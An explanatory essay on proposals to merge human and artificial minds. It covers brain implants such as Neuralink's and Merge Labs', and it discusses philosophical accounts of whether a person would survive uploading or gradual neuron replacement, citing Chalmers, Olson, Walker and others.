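# Merging human and AI minds: who would survive, and whose values

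## What merging with AI could mean

A merger of human and artificial intelligence would join a biological mind and a digital one so closely that they no longer worked as separate agents. A digital mind is any mind that runs on computing hardware, whether an AI system or an emulated human brain, and it may or may not be conscious. Proposals range from electrodes in the brain to uploading, the transfer of a whole human mind to a computer. Nobody has yet achieved a merger this close, but companies are raising money to pursue it. Philosophers have argued since John Locke in the seventeenth century about what kinds of change a person could survive. Even people who would welcome a merger disagree about its purpose and about whose wishes would shape the result.

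### Why some technologists want it

In *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the date of a merger between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He called this process co-evolution, since people improve the algorithms and the algorithms change people. He left the merger's final form open, writing that people might put electrodes in their brains or might "all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

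Altman argues for merging on the grounds that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he says, they will come into conflict, so the best case is a single team whose members care about one another's well-being. The alternative he offers is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a larger one) and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

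Altman's argument depends mostly on the step about conflict, which is weaker than it looks. In his example, the parties conflict because both want a position that only one can hold. The history of human wars suggests that belonging to different species has little to do with it. Members of a merged population would still fight if they wanted incompatible things, and a separate AI with no wish for dominance would not start the fight. Merging therefore helps only if it changes what the parties want or ties their fortunes together. Altman assumes they would care about each other but doesn't explain why.

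By 2026 Altman was describing something more modest. In a post on X from around the start of May, he wrote of wanting to "augment and elevate" people and not to build "entities to replace them" (covered in Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). A month later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's statement of its plans, compared AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. None of this strictly contradicts the essay, since the post was mostly about jobs. But the essay's case for merging assumes that AI will be a rival with wants of its own, so it does not apply to AI that is a tool. Altman is still involved in literal merging as a co-founder of Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that OpenAI helped to fund in January 2026.

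Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has given two reasons for merging with AI, one of which concerns power. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, from 2017, Musk predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence "by a lot", after which a small group might monopolize it or the AI itself might go rogue. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said that other primates ended up in small habitats and zoos once humans became much smarter than they were. Neuralink's long-term aim was "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" that would keep intelligence from becoming a monopoly. The idea has spread beyond Musk. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until brain implants can augment the children's intelligence.

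Musk's other reason concerns speed. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an August 2024 interview published by the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second on average over a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody says that many words. An AI might communicate at terabits per second, and he says that even for a friendly AI, talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". Musk thought Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years. Muskwiki, an unofficial compilation of his remarks, also attributes to him the claim that much faster output would "better align collective human will with AI".

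A faster channel is only useful if the brain has more to send. Musk partly conceded this to Fridman, saying that squeezing a thought into a few words may force a speaker to find what is essential in it, and that people with faster links would probably just become more verbose. A faster link could also leave either the person or the machine in control. Musk thinks the cortex, the planning part of the brain, is smarter than the older limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to satisfy that system's urges. In his view, phones and laptops are a third layer that serves the other two, and a benign AI might join it, with humans as its "source of will". Altman instead saw phones as controlling their owners. A closer connection would extend a person's will if Musk is right, but could replace it if Altman is.

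### Six forms of merger

"The merge" covers several quite different procedures. The table puts them in order of how much of the biological mind remains.

| Form | What happens | What remains of the biological mind |
|---|---|---|
| Close use of a separate AI | A person relies on an AI through speech, text and screens | All of it |
| Implant | Sensors or stimulators in or near the brain link it to a computer | All of it, with a new input or output |
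| Exocortex | An artificial extension works with the brain as closely as the brain's own regions work together | The whole brain, as one part of a larger mind |
| Gradual replacement | Working artificial parts take the place of brain parts, a few at a time | Less at each step, and finally nothing |
| Scan-and-copy | Engineers record a brain and build an emulation from the record | Nothing in the copy; the original may or may not outlast the recording |
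| Fusion | Two minds become one | No separate mind, though living tissue might go on working inside the new one |

Altman's friendship with a chatbot belongs in the top row. It is a merger only in a loose sense, because the person and the chatbot are still two parties to a conversation.

**Implants.** Public descriptions of brain implants have gone well beyond what the hardware does. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story that shares its title with Altman's essay, the journalist Ashlee Vance wrote that Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, would have AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh has had no use of his limbs since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The threads pick up electrical activity when he intends a movement, and software uses it to move a cursor. According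 to Neuralink, the device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, though Musk told Fridman that only 10 to 15 percent of them were working in Arbaugh and about 400 in the second patient. The implant gives Arbaugh, who had been tapping a screen with a mouth stick, a far better way to use a computer, but it does not make him and the computer one agent.

Speech implants work on the same principle. *Superintelligence Superintimate50* (2026) describes a system that records 192 channels in slices of 50 milliseconds. A neural network turns the count of nerve impulses in each slice into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and a language model assembles these into sentences at 62 words per minute. The recordings come from brain areas that prepare and command movement, so the system can decode what a person is trying to say but not their other thoughts.

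Neuralink had two patients in August 2024, and Musk hoped for ten by the end of that year. It had seven in June 2025, according to Neurotech Reports, which said the older company Blackrock Neurotech had far more implanted users. By November 2026 Neuralink had more than 30, and it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, may be eligible. Silverman pointed out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the approval covers the trial, not the implant.

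The performance figures are good by medical standards but tiny by the standards of Musk's argument. Participants have typed 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the company is aiming for 140 through speech. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reported that Neuralink had trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that users now moved a cursor faster than healthy people do. Forty words a minute is about four characters a second. A character drawn from 26 letters and a space carries at most 4.75 bits, so the upper limit is roughly 20 bits per second. The megabit that Musk mentioned in 2024 is 50,000 times more. In 2017 Musk also told Wait But Why that people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in 8 to 10 years. That period ends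 in 2027, and the implant is still experimental even for people with severe paralysis.

Nearly all of these signals travel out of the brain. Sending signals in with any precision is harder. Some deep brain stimulation systems already adjust their pulses in real time to the activity they detect in the patient's brain. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people through a chip with 1,680 channels, and Musk expects its images to be coarse at first. The implant was still an ambition in late October, when *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported on Musk's plans for it.

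Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes", according to a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). It started with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders explained that electrodes reach a few millimeters into the brain and detect only the neurons beside them, while ultrasound penetrates many centimeters. Ultrasound can resolve details of about a hundred microns, but a point that size still contains many neurons, so Merge Labs would introduce proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity show up more clearly.

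Most of that technology does not exist in usable form. No current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through an adult brain, and one of the founders, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years. Others are trying different ways to get past the skull. In the post *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), Aleph, a company with a competing device, says 1,000 electrodes can capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain. The post includes a detailed ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Blood flow is an indirect sign of what neurons are doing, so the method is still some way from reading thoughts. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that the futurist has joined Subsense, which plans a nanoparticle interface that requires no surgery.

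**Exocortex.** An exocortex would need broad coverage of the brain and precise two-way communication with it, and nobody has built one. Wait But Why imagined how it might feel. At one level, a person who wants a fact simply knows it, and can't tell whether it came from their brain or a distant server. At a higher level, the person takes in *Moby Dick* in an instant and comes away with thoughts and opinions about it. The writer Ramez Naam thought both were possible in time, but that the higher level would take very long, if it ever came. A ready-made opinion would carry a slant from its source, so it could change a person's outlook more than a fact would.

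Gradually replacing a brain with artificial parts is still a thought experiment. The parts would have to do everything the original tissue did, and neuroscientists do not yet know everything it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several features whose importance remains unclear, including the direct electrical junctions between neurons, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

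Scanning and copying a brain is limited by the same lack of knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation gives them because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent a plausible answer, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, an AI that only imitates how a dead relative talked, however convincingly, is not an upload of that person.

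As of September 2025, researchers had complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of several adult fruit flies. They had also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still checking the reconstructions for errors. Models built on the worm's map reproduce particular behaviors, and whole-brain fly models reproduce some known circuit activity. But no method had recorded every impulse from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and nobody can yet reliably work out what a circuit does from its wiring alone. Such data is scarcer than computing power, since clusters of graphics processors have already run simulations near the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons.

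The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Mapping also destroys the brain, because technicians fix it with chemicals after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and image each one. With present methods, the original would not survive to be compared with the copy.

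**Fusion** has no prototype. Musk has spoken of signals being exchanged between Neuralink users. This would be an early stage of coalescence, the joining of minds by direct connections. How conflicting values would combine as the connections grew is a separate problem.

### Four accounts of personal identity

Whether anyone would survive the more drastic procedures depends on what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one. "Same" here means numerically identical, or one thing rather than two. Two new coins can be exactly alike and still be two coins, and a woman of seventy is the same person as the girl she was at ten, even though she hardly resembles her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* treats this question as literally a matter of life and death, since the right answer would determine which changes a person survives.

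Suppose surgeons scan the brain of a dying woman named Ruth and destroy it in the process. A computer then runs an emulation that wakes up with her memories, temper and intention to make peace with her brother. Is the emulation Ruth?

On the **psychological account**, which descends from Locke, the emulation probably is Ruth. What matters is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of direct links between memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits. These direct links, called psychological connectedness, come in degrees and fade over the years, but the chain can still connect an old woman to a childhood she has forgotten. It also connects Ruth to the emulation if a scan is an acceptable way to pass on a mind.

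On the **biological account**, which Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon defend in different versions, Ruth is a living human body or organism, and she died during the scan. The emulation is something new that has her memories and mistakenly believes it is Ruth.

The **further-fact account**, or Simple View, holds that identity is a further fact beyond both kinds of continuity, which are only evidence for it. Older versions place this fact in a soul, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender need not do so. On this view, even a complete examination of the brain and the program might not settle whether the emulation is Ruth.

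The **closest-continuer account** comes from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On this account, Ruth is whichever later being continues her most closely, as long as it continues her closely enough and no other being does so equally well. The emulation may well be Ruth, because her brain is gone. If the scan had left her brain intact, the woman in the bed would have been Ruth and the same emulation would have been a copy.

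It seems odd that what happens in the bed should decide who is in the computer, but the psychological account needs some rule like this. Engineers could start two emulations from one scan, and each would be psychologically continuous with Ruth. Identity is transitive, so if Ruth were both emulations, they would be the same person as each other, but they are plainly two people.

A gradual merge raises a different problem, because there might be no moment at which one person plausibly stopped and another began. For example, an implant could grow into an exocortex and then take over from failing tissue. Altman expected the merge to be gradual and people to hardly notice it. Yet many philosophers hold that identity has to be all or nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this intuition with the claim that nobody can be a bit dead, any more than a bit pregnant, but adds that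 there may be good reasons to reject it.

### The person, humanity and the values

Agreeing on whether Ruth survives would not settle what becomes of humanity. If the psychological account is right and everybody uploads, nobody will have died, but there may be no human organisms left. A more likely future is a mixed population of unmodified humans, augmented humans, uploads and AIs. Whether either population counts as "humanity" depends on whether the word means a species, a line of descent or a way of life, and no theory of individual survival can decide that.

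A mind's values can persist or change regardless of whether the person survives or remains human. Values are the things a mind cares about for their own sake and is disposed to pursue, as distinct from what it knows or can do. If the biological account is right, Ruth is dead, but the emulation will still try to make peace with her brother. Values can also change while the person stays alive and as human as before. Wait But Why described a hacker who uses a brain interface to alter someone's vote, so that the victim feels strongly about a candidate and cannot tell that the feeling came from outside. Values can also drift over years without anyone choosing the change.

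Altman's fear of a fading side branch is about humanity, and his hope for one caring team is about values. His essay doesn't address whether the individuals who merge would still exist afterward. Musk's "source of will" is also a claim about values, and it would hold even if the humans supplying the will were later copies of the original people. The amount of biology that survives doesn't determine how much is at risk either. A brain implant that moves a cursor may leave its user's values unchanged, while years of close friendship with a chatbot could change them without any device in the brain.

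## The case that a person could survive the change

Ruth's emulation could fail to be Ruth in two ways. It might talk and plan as she did but experience nothing, or it might have a mental life as rich as hers and still be someone else. The philosopher David Chalmers has made the most detailed optimistic case. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he argues first that a good enough emulation would be conscious, and then that a person could become one. He is more confident about the first claim, and says he has no settled view of personal identity.

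### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Biological theories of consciousness, which are separate from the biological account of identity, hold that only living things can have experiences. Functionalist theories hold that the right pattern of cause and effect among the parts is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He argues that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either. At best, this leaves the two theories equally plausible, since neurons evidently do produce experience. To argue that functionalism is more plausible, he relies on a thought experiment.

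In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) first defines what an artificial brain would have to copy. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. A system's functional organization consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organization in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and are in corresponding states.

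Chalmers then imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, players in bright red and yellow, and a throbbing headache. Someone replaces one of his neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and produces the same responses, then does the same to a neighboring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need no converters between them. The replacement continues until no neurons remain. The result, which he calls Robot, behaves exactly as he would have. If Robot nevertheless experiences nothing, experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way, either suddenly or by fading.

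If experience disappeared suddenly as chips replaced a person's neurons, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. An engineer could then switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any that physicists have found, at a point that is quite arbitrary. Attributing the loss to a larger component doesn't solve the problem, because the engineer could replace that component in smaller and smaller pieces until the loss depended on a few molecules.

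Chalmers argues against fading by describing Joe, who is about halfway between Chalmers and Robot. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and has only a twinge of headache. But he still functions just as Chalmers does, so he raves about the uniforms and complains about the noise. He would be awake and rational yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, which Chalmers finds implausible. When people fall asleep, their experience fades, but so do their abilities. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. He concludes that experience would most probably remain throughout the change, and that Robot would have it too.

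John Searle, who rejected the idea that running a program could be enough for a mind, thought that Joe might know perfectly well what was happening. Joe would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that Joe could not come to this horrified realization, because a new belief needs some process to embody it, and every process in Joe's head matches one that originally went with enjoying the game.

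Even if Ruth's emulation had experiences, they might differ from hers, with blue where she saw red. Chalmers argues against this by imagining a backup circuit. If silicon changed the colors a person saw, somewhere in the series two systems that differed in at most a tenth of their parts would see noticeably different colors. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would make an apple look blue instead of red, and then red again, but the person would notice no change even while paying full attention.

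All of this depends on functional isomorphs being possible, and nobody yet knows whether chips could do everything that brain tissue does. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replies that engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. An artificial brain would then still be possible, but a person couldn't run on an ordinary computer. It may also turn out that only neurons and similar cells can do what neurons do. Chalmers's principle could then be true without helping Ruth.

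The argument also assumes that rational, conscious beings can generally tell what they are experiencing. Chalmers presents this as an empirical regularity, but all the evidence for it comes from people with biological brains. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is plainly failing, and that calling him healthy because he functions like the original begs the question. An experiment wouldn't settle the dispute, because the subject would report that nothing had changed whichever side was right.

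People often repeat the argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction in which one chip makes no difference to consciousness, nor does the next, so a brain full of chips makes none. The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers's version allows that consciousness might shrink along a continuum, and gives a separate reason to think that nobody could be in Joe's position.

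Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts that difference but answers the argument another way. The paper's example is a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze stands on the pedestal, but a bronze of someone else never stands there. If an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, the same could happen to Joe. It would be indeterminate whether he was having the original vivid experience, but he would definitely be having no other, so nobody would be both conscious and badly deluded.

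This reply works only if consciousness can have borderline cases. Many philosophers find such cases unintelligible, though the slow evolution of animals from single cells gives some reason to expect them. The conscious parts of a brain must also depend on the whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first and leave Joe blind without his knowing it. For readers who reject borderline cases, Mogensen defends sudden disappearance with another comparison. Someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The sentence still describes bright socks until the marks are too faint to be a sentence. A biological theory of consciousness can therefore survive the replacement argument, but only with some contested assumptions.

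### From one percent to the whole brain

A conscious emulation might still be someone else, as an exact twin would be. Chalmers's positive argument about identity concerns a man called Dave, whose brain surgeons replace with silicon at a rate of 1 percent a month for 100 months. If Daveₙ is the system after *n* months, the argument runs:

1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
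2. If each is the same person as the next, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity. The first is hard to deny because anyone who does must say that some replacement of 1 percent ends a life. If the surgeons went more slowly, replacing one neuron at a time, the same person would have to say that replacing a single neuron can be fatal. Yet neurons die all the time without anyone supposing that the person has died too.

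But small changes can add up. If being Dave depends on having Dave's original tissue, each month's operation removes one percentage point of what matters, and by the hundredth month none is left. No single operation looks fatal, just as removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. An opponent can therefore say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave survives almost wholly as Dave₁, about half as Dave₅₀ and not at all as Dave₁₀₀.

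Chalmers grants that his argument has the form of a slippery slope. But he finds degrees of survival counterintuitive, and adds that if replacement gradually kills Dave, the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain may be gradually killing everyone. A defender of the biological account can reply to the second point that an organism stays alive by taking in food and renewing its cells, and that a chip takes no part in that. Chalmers also has no equivalent of Joe here, because a half-surviving Dave, though strange, need not be deluded about anything. The argument from small steps therefore persuades mainly people who already doubt that the original tissue matters.

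A second argument is stronger because it relies on continuity of consciousness, which the operations don't diminish. Suppose that Dave stays awake while surgeons replace his neurons over several hours. Swapping one neuron doesn't interrupt his consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next, as a single stream, through the whole operation. Chalmers says that the original person survives where there is a single stream. Dreamless sleep doesn't refute this, because the claim is only that an unbroken stream is enough for survival, not that it is necessary. But the premise that swapping one neuron doesn't interrupt consciousness is taken from the case of Joe, and anyone who thinks a person is an organism will deny that a single stream is enough for survival.

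Chalmers then speeds up the process from hours to minutes to seconds, and asks why replacing the whole brain at once should be any different. He is unsure, because an opposing argument from scans that leave the original alive seems to him about as strong. He would happily undergo gradual replacement, but would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. He also predicts that once people have friends who have been through gradual replacement, the belief that it kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He may be right about what people would believe, but the friends would be just as reassuring if gradual replacement did kill.

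Philosophers were divided on the closest question they had been asked, which was whether a person would survive a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned toward survival and 31 percent leaned toward death. Supporters of the psychological account favored survival by 67 percent to 22, while supporters of the biological account favored death by 70 to 12.

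### Surviving as a pattern

Many technologists regard a person as a pattern. Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, says that the molecules in his body and brain change within weeks while their organization persists, like the shape of water rushing past rocks in a stream. He overstates the turnover, since neurons in the cortex mostly keep their original DNA for life, but plenty of other material does change. *This is your brain on neural implants* concludes that artificial parts will be "just another example of the continual turnover of parts that comprise us". The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues similarly that a preserved brain could preserve a self.

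Kurzweil himself saw a problem with the idea that a person is a pattern. If someone woke him to say that a copy of him was running on better hardware and his old body was no longer needed, he would object. The copy would share his pattern without being him, so destroying the original would be the end of him. Yet gradual replacement also leaves a new Kurzweil and no old one, and nature is already replacing him gradually. He left the puzzle unsolved. Part of it comes from the word "pattern", which can mean one continuing arrangement in one place or a design that many things can share. His comparison of a person to the pattern water makes in a stream supports the first meaning, since a matching ripple in another stream would be a different ripple. The claim that a person could survive being scanned and copied depends on the second meaning.

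Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts both meanings and says that a person can survive in one sense but not the other. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens, or particular instances, of a single type. Shakespeare's own manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but people can still read the play. In Walker's view, bodily continuity makes someone the same token, and psychological continuity makes someone the same type. A scan that destroyed Ruth's brain would destroy the token but preserve the type. A thousand emulations of her would be different tokens of that type, which would be no more of a problem than owning two copies of *Hamlet*.

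Walker uses a thought experiment to argue that Ruth should care about her type. Aliens warn you that a stroke tonight will ruin your memory and intelligence. They can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but they insist that only one of you may live. Most people he asked preferred the replica to survive, yet most of the students and friends he asked about the teletransporter would not step into it just to avoid three weeks on a spaceship. He explains that losing the token is a real loss, worth accepting only for a large gain. Backup copies and far greater intelligence might be a large enough gain.

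People might also choose the replica because they want someone competent to look after their families and finish their work. Walker excludes this by stipulating that the choice is purely selfish and that you want to finish your novel yourself. With those conditions added, his informal poll is much weaker evidence, because the two sides dispute whether a selfish person has any reason to pick the replica. His other case, in which everyone learns that aliens have been vaporizing and rebuilding their bodies every night, is harder to explain away. Walker doubts that any parent would then disown their children on the grounds that the parent had existed only since that morning.

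In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading requires something like Walker's type. A fax machine sends instructions for printing a duplicate, and the original sheet stays where it was. Scanning a brain also provides instructions for making a duplicate, so Ruth can be uploaded only if she is the information in her brain rather than the brain itself. That would make her an abstract object, like a novel, which can be preserved by digitizing it, whereas a digitized painting is only an image of the painting. If Ruth is like the novel, every emulation has as good a claim to be her as the woman in the bed.

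According to Goldwater, this conflicts with all the leading theories of identity, because they treat a person as one particular thing. He says even Locke's theory does. When Locke imagines a prince's soul carrying the prince's memories into a cobbler's body, the memories move with the soul and no copy stays behind. Goldwater also denies that gradual replacement is a kind of uploading, just as replacing a sheet of paper fiber by fiber is not faxing it. So even if Dave survived having his neurons replaced, that would be no reason to think he could survive a scan. The objection fits chips inside the skull better than another procedure that Chalmers describes, in which the processing leaves the body because tiny devices learn what each neuron does and transfer its work by radio to a computer elsewhere.

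Goldwater claims only that those who believe in uploading should defend the idea that people are abstract, not that the idea is true. Derek Parfit thought it would be inappropriate to love a type as one loves a person. Goldwater replies that people love books and symphonies. Eric Olson objects that abstract objects don't do anything, and Goldwater suggests that their physical copies could do the acting for them. But this concedes a lot, because if the physical copies act and feel, then the person who dreads the scanner is a copy, and she wants to know whether that copy will wake up.

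### A criterion for digital minds

Moving and duplicating are already practical matters for minds that run on computers. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) proposes a criterion for when two systems have the same self, which would apply to AI systems and, in principle, to people. A functional self has four components: attributing some states and actions to itself, autobiographical memory, a model of itself with beliefs of its own, and goals by which it evaluates outcomes. Each counts only if it affects what the system does. An agent that describes itself as loving chocolate but never chooses any has only a self-description. Two systems have the same functional self to the degree that these components currently have similar contents and effects, regardless of how they came about.

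| What happens to a digital mind | Verdict under the criterion |
|---|---|
| Its memories and commitments move to a different AI model and still guide its choices | The same functional self |
| Two copies start from one saved state | The same at first, then less and less alike |
| Operators restore an earlier saved state | The self of that earlier state, without anything acquired since |
| A new agent gets the same character description but no memories | A similar character, not the same self |
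| The agent keeps its memory files but stops using them | Not the same self |
| Another agent acquires equivalent contents by a different route | The same self, despite the different history |

An accurate emulation of Ruth would pass this test, while a chatbot that only had her manner would fail. The last row is harder to accept. Chalmers asks whether an AI that rebuilt Einstein's mind from records such as letters and recordings would bring him back or make a copy of him. Yoshizawa and Kanai would say that the rebuilt mind had the same functional self as Einstein if its contents and their roles matched his, even with no causal link to his brain.

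Their treatment of memory also has an awkward result. They count a self as continuous with an earlier stage only if it now remembers that stage's experiences and commitments as its own and uses them. A woman of seventy who has forgotten being ten would therefore not be continuous with the girl she was, though she would be on the psychological account. An upload that lived for centuries would often face this problem.

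Experiments could show whether the criterion is useful. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose comparing an agent that carries over the contents of its own history with one that has the same contents in someone else's wording and never lived through the events. If the two make systematically different choices about themselves, the four components leave something out. But no experiment could show that survival consists in having the same contents, because Yoshizawa and Kanai propose that as a definition. They do not assume that this definition settles numerical identity or the continuity of experience, and they call moving a human mind into a language model a demanding thought experiment.

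The criterion does have a practical consequence for copies. If welfare depends on an agent's goals and commitments, deleting the original after a successful move need not harm the agent's interests, because the same self continues elsewhere with the same projects. Yoshizawa and Kanai make an exception for an agent committed to continuing in the particular physical system it is running on, as most people about to enter a brain scanner probably would be.

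## The case that merger would end the person

Pessimists about merger rely on three arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that an upload is only a copy. The second is that a person is a living animal, which no procedure could move into a computer. The third is that digital parts may not support consciousness, so an upload or a heavily modified brain might experience nothing. These arguments can succeed or fail separately. Ruth's emulation could be conscious and still be a copy, and her body could stay alive after chips had ended her consciousness.

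### Why an upload might be a copy

The argument that makes Chalmers hesitate before a destructive scan starts with a harmless one. Engineers record Dave's brain without damaging it and run an emulation, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. DigiDave presumably has some rights. But BioDave would naturally keep Dave's possessions and friends, and the obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave. The argument then runs:

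1. When the brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, then DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. Therefore, when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the engineers build DigiDave the same way in both cases. Destroying a brain in another room does nothing to DigiDave, so it is hard to see how it could turn him into Dave.

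The closest-continuer account rejects that premise, because DigiDave becomes Dave's closest continuer once BioDave is gone. Dave's survival then depends on whether he has a rival. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, shows how strange such rules can become. Suppose a person survives only if exactly one later being is psychologically continuous with them. If Martians secretly scanned Olson's brain without harming it and ran the result, there would be two such beings, so he would cease to exist mid-sentence and someone with his memories would finish it. Ranking BioDave above DigiDave avoids this, but only because BioDave has the original brain. Olson asks why the original matter should count here if people can survive without it whenever there is no rival.

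An optimist could reject the first premise instead and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and they can't both be him, just as two emulations couldn't both be Ruth.

Olson also describes a problem that arises even with only one copy. In his example, the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain and wants a replica to answer its long list of questions. It doesn't want to bring back Wittgenstein himself, because it thinks he has suffered enough. The Austrian society has the same scan and does want him back, to attract visitors. If uploading can bring a person back, both projects should be possible, but the two societies would have to do exactly the same thing, so there would be no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and making someone just like him.

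Walker could accept that result, since on his view both societies would produce the same type. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, replies that the comparison between a mind and a book leaves out the reader. Two people reading the same page of *Ulysses* at the same pace, with no other thoughts, might briefly have identical minds, but they would still be two people. One could deny this by saying that all minds share a single self. Hauskeller points out that uploading would then be pointless, because everyone already lives on in everyone else.

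The philosopher Susan Schneider makes the point with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. In a Nautilus extract from her book *Artificial You*, she describes Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when a doctor tells him he can come out, he is still in his old body and still dying. The android gets his legal identity and possessions, and Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon.

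Schneider argues that a person has to follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake's path leads from the laboratory to the spaceship, while the android's history would have to jump from one body to another. This condition gives the answer most readers want, but someone who thinks that people are like novels will ask why they need a continuous path. The case also depends on a scan that produces a duplicate, whereas surgeons who replace Dave's brain 1 percent at a time never create a second Dave.

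### Why a person might be an animal

Olson argues that uploading can't work because people are material things, and that the trouble with copies follows from this. A material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as a human body very nearly does, but not all at once. A shoe can't be sent by telegraph, because moving it means moving at least some of its matter. The same is true of a person, and a scan moves only information.

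He then asks what kind of material thing a person is. Someone who looks in a mirror sees an animal, which has the same size, weight and temperature as the person looking. A scan might leave that animal unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it would not turn the animal into information that travels to the computer. The animal was once an embryo of a few dozen cells, and no computer ever was. The same problem arises if people are brains, because no computer was once three pounds of soft tissue. So if uploading is possible, people are not animals or brains even now.

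Joseph Corabi and Schneider reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Olson, they argue that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't have gaps in their existence. Olson says he can't follow their argument for the second claim. He suspects that if such gaps are impossible, it is because a material thing must help cause its own continued existence. Food and medicine can contribute, but they can't be the only causes.

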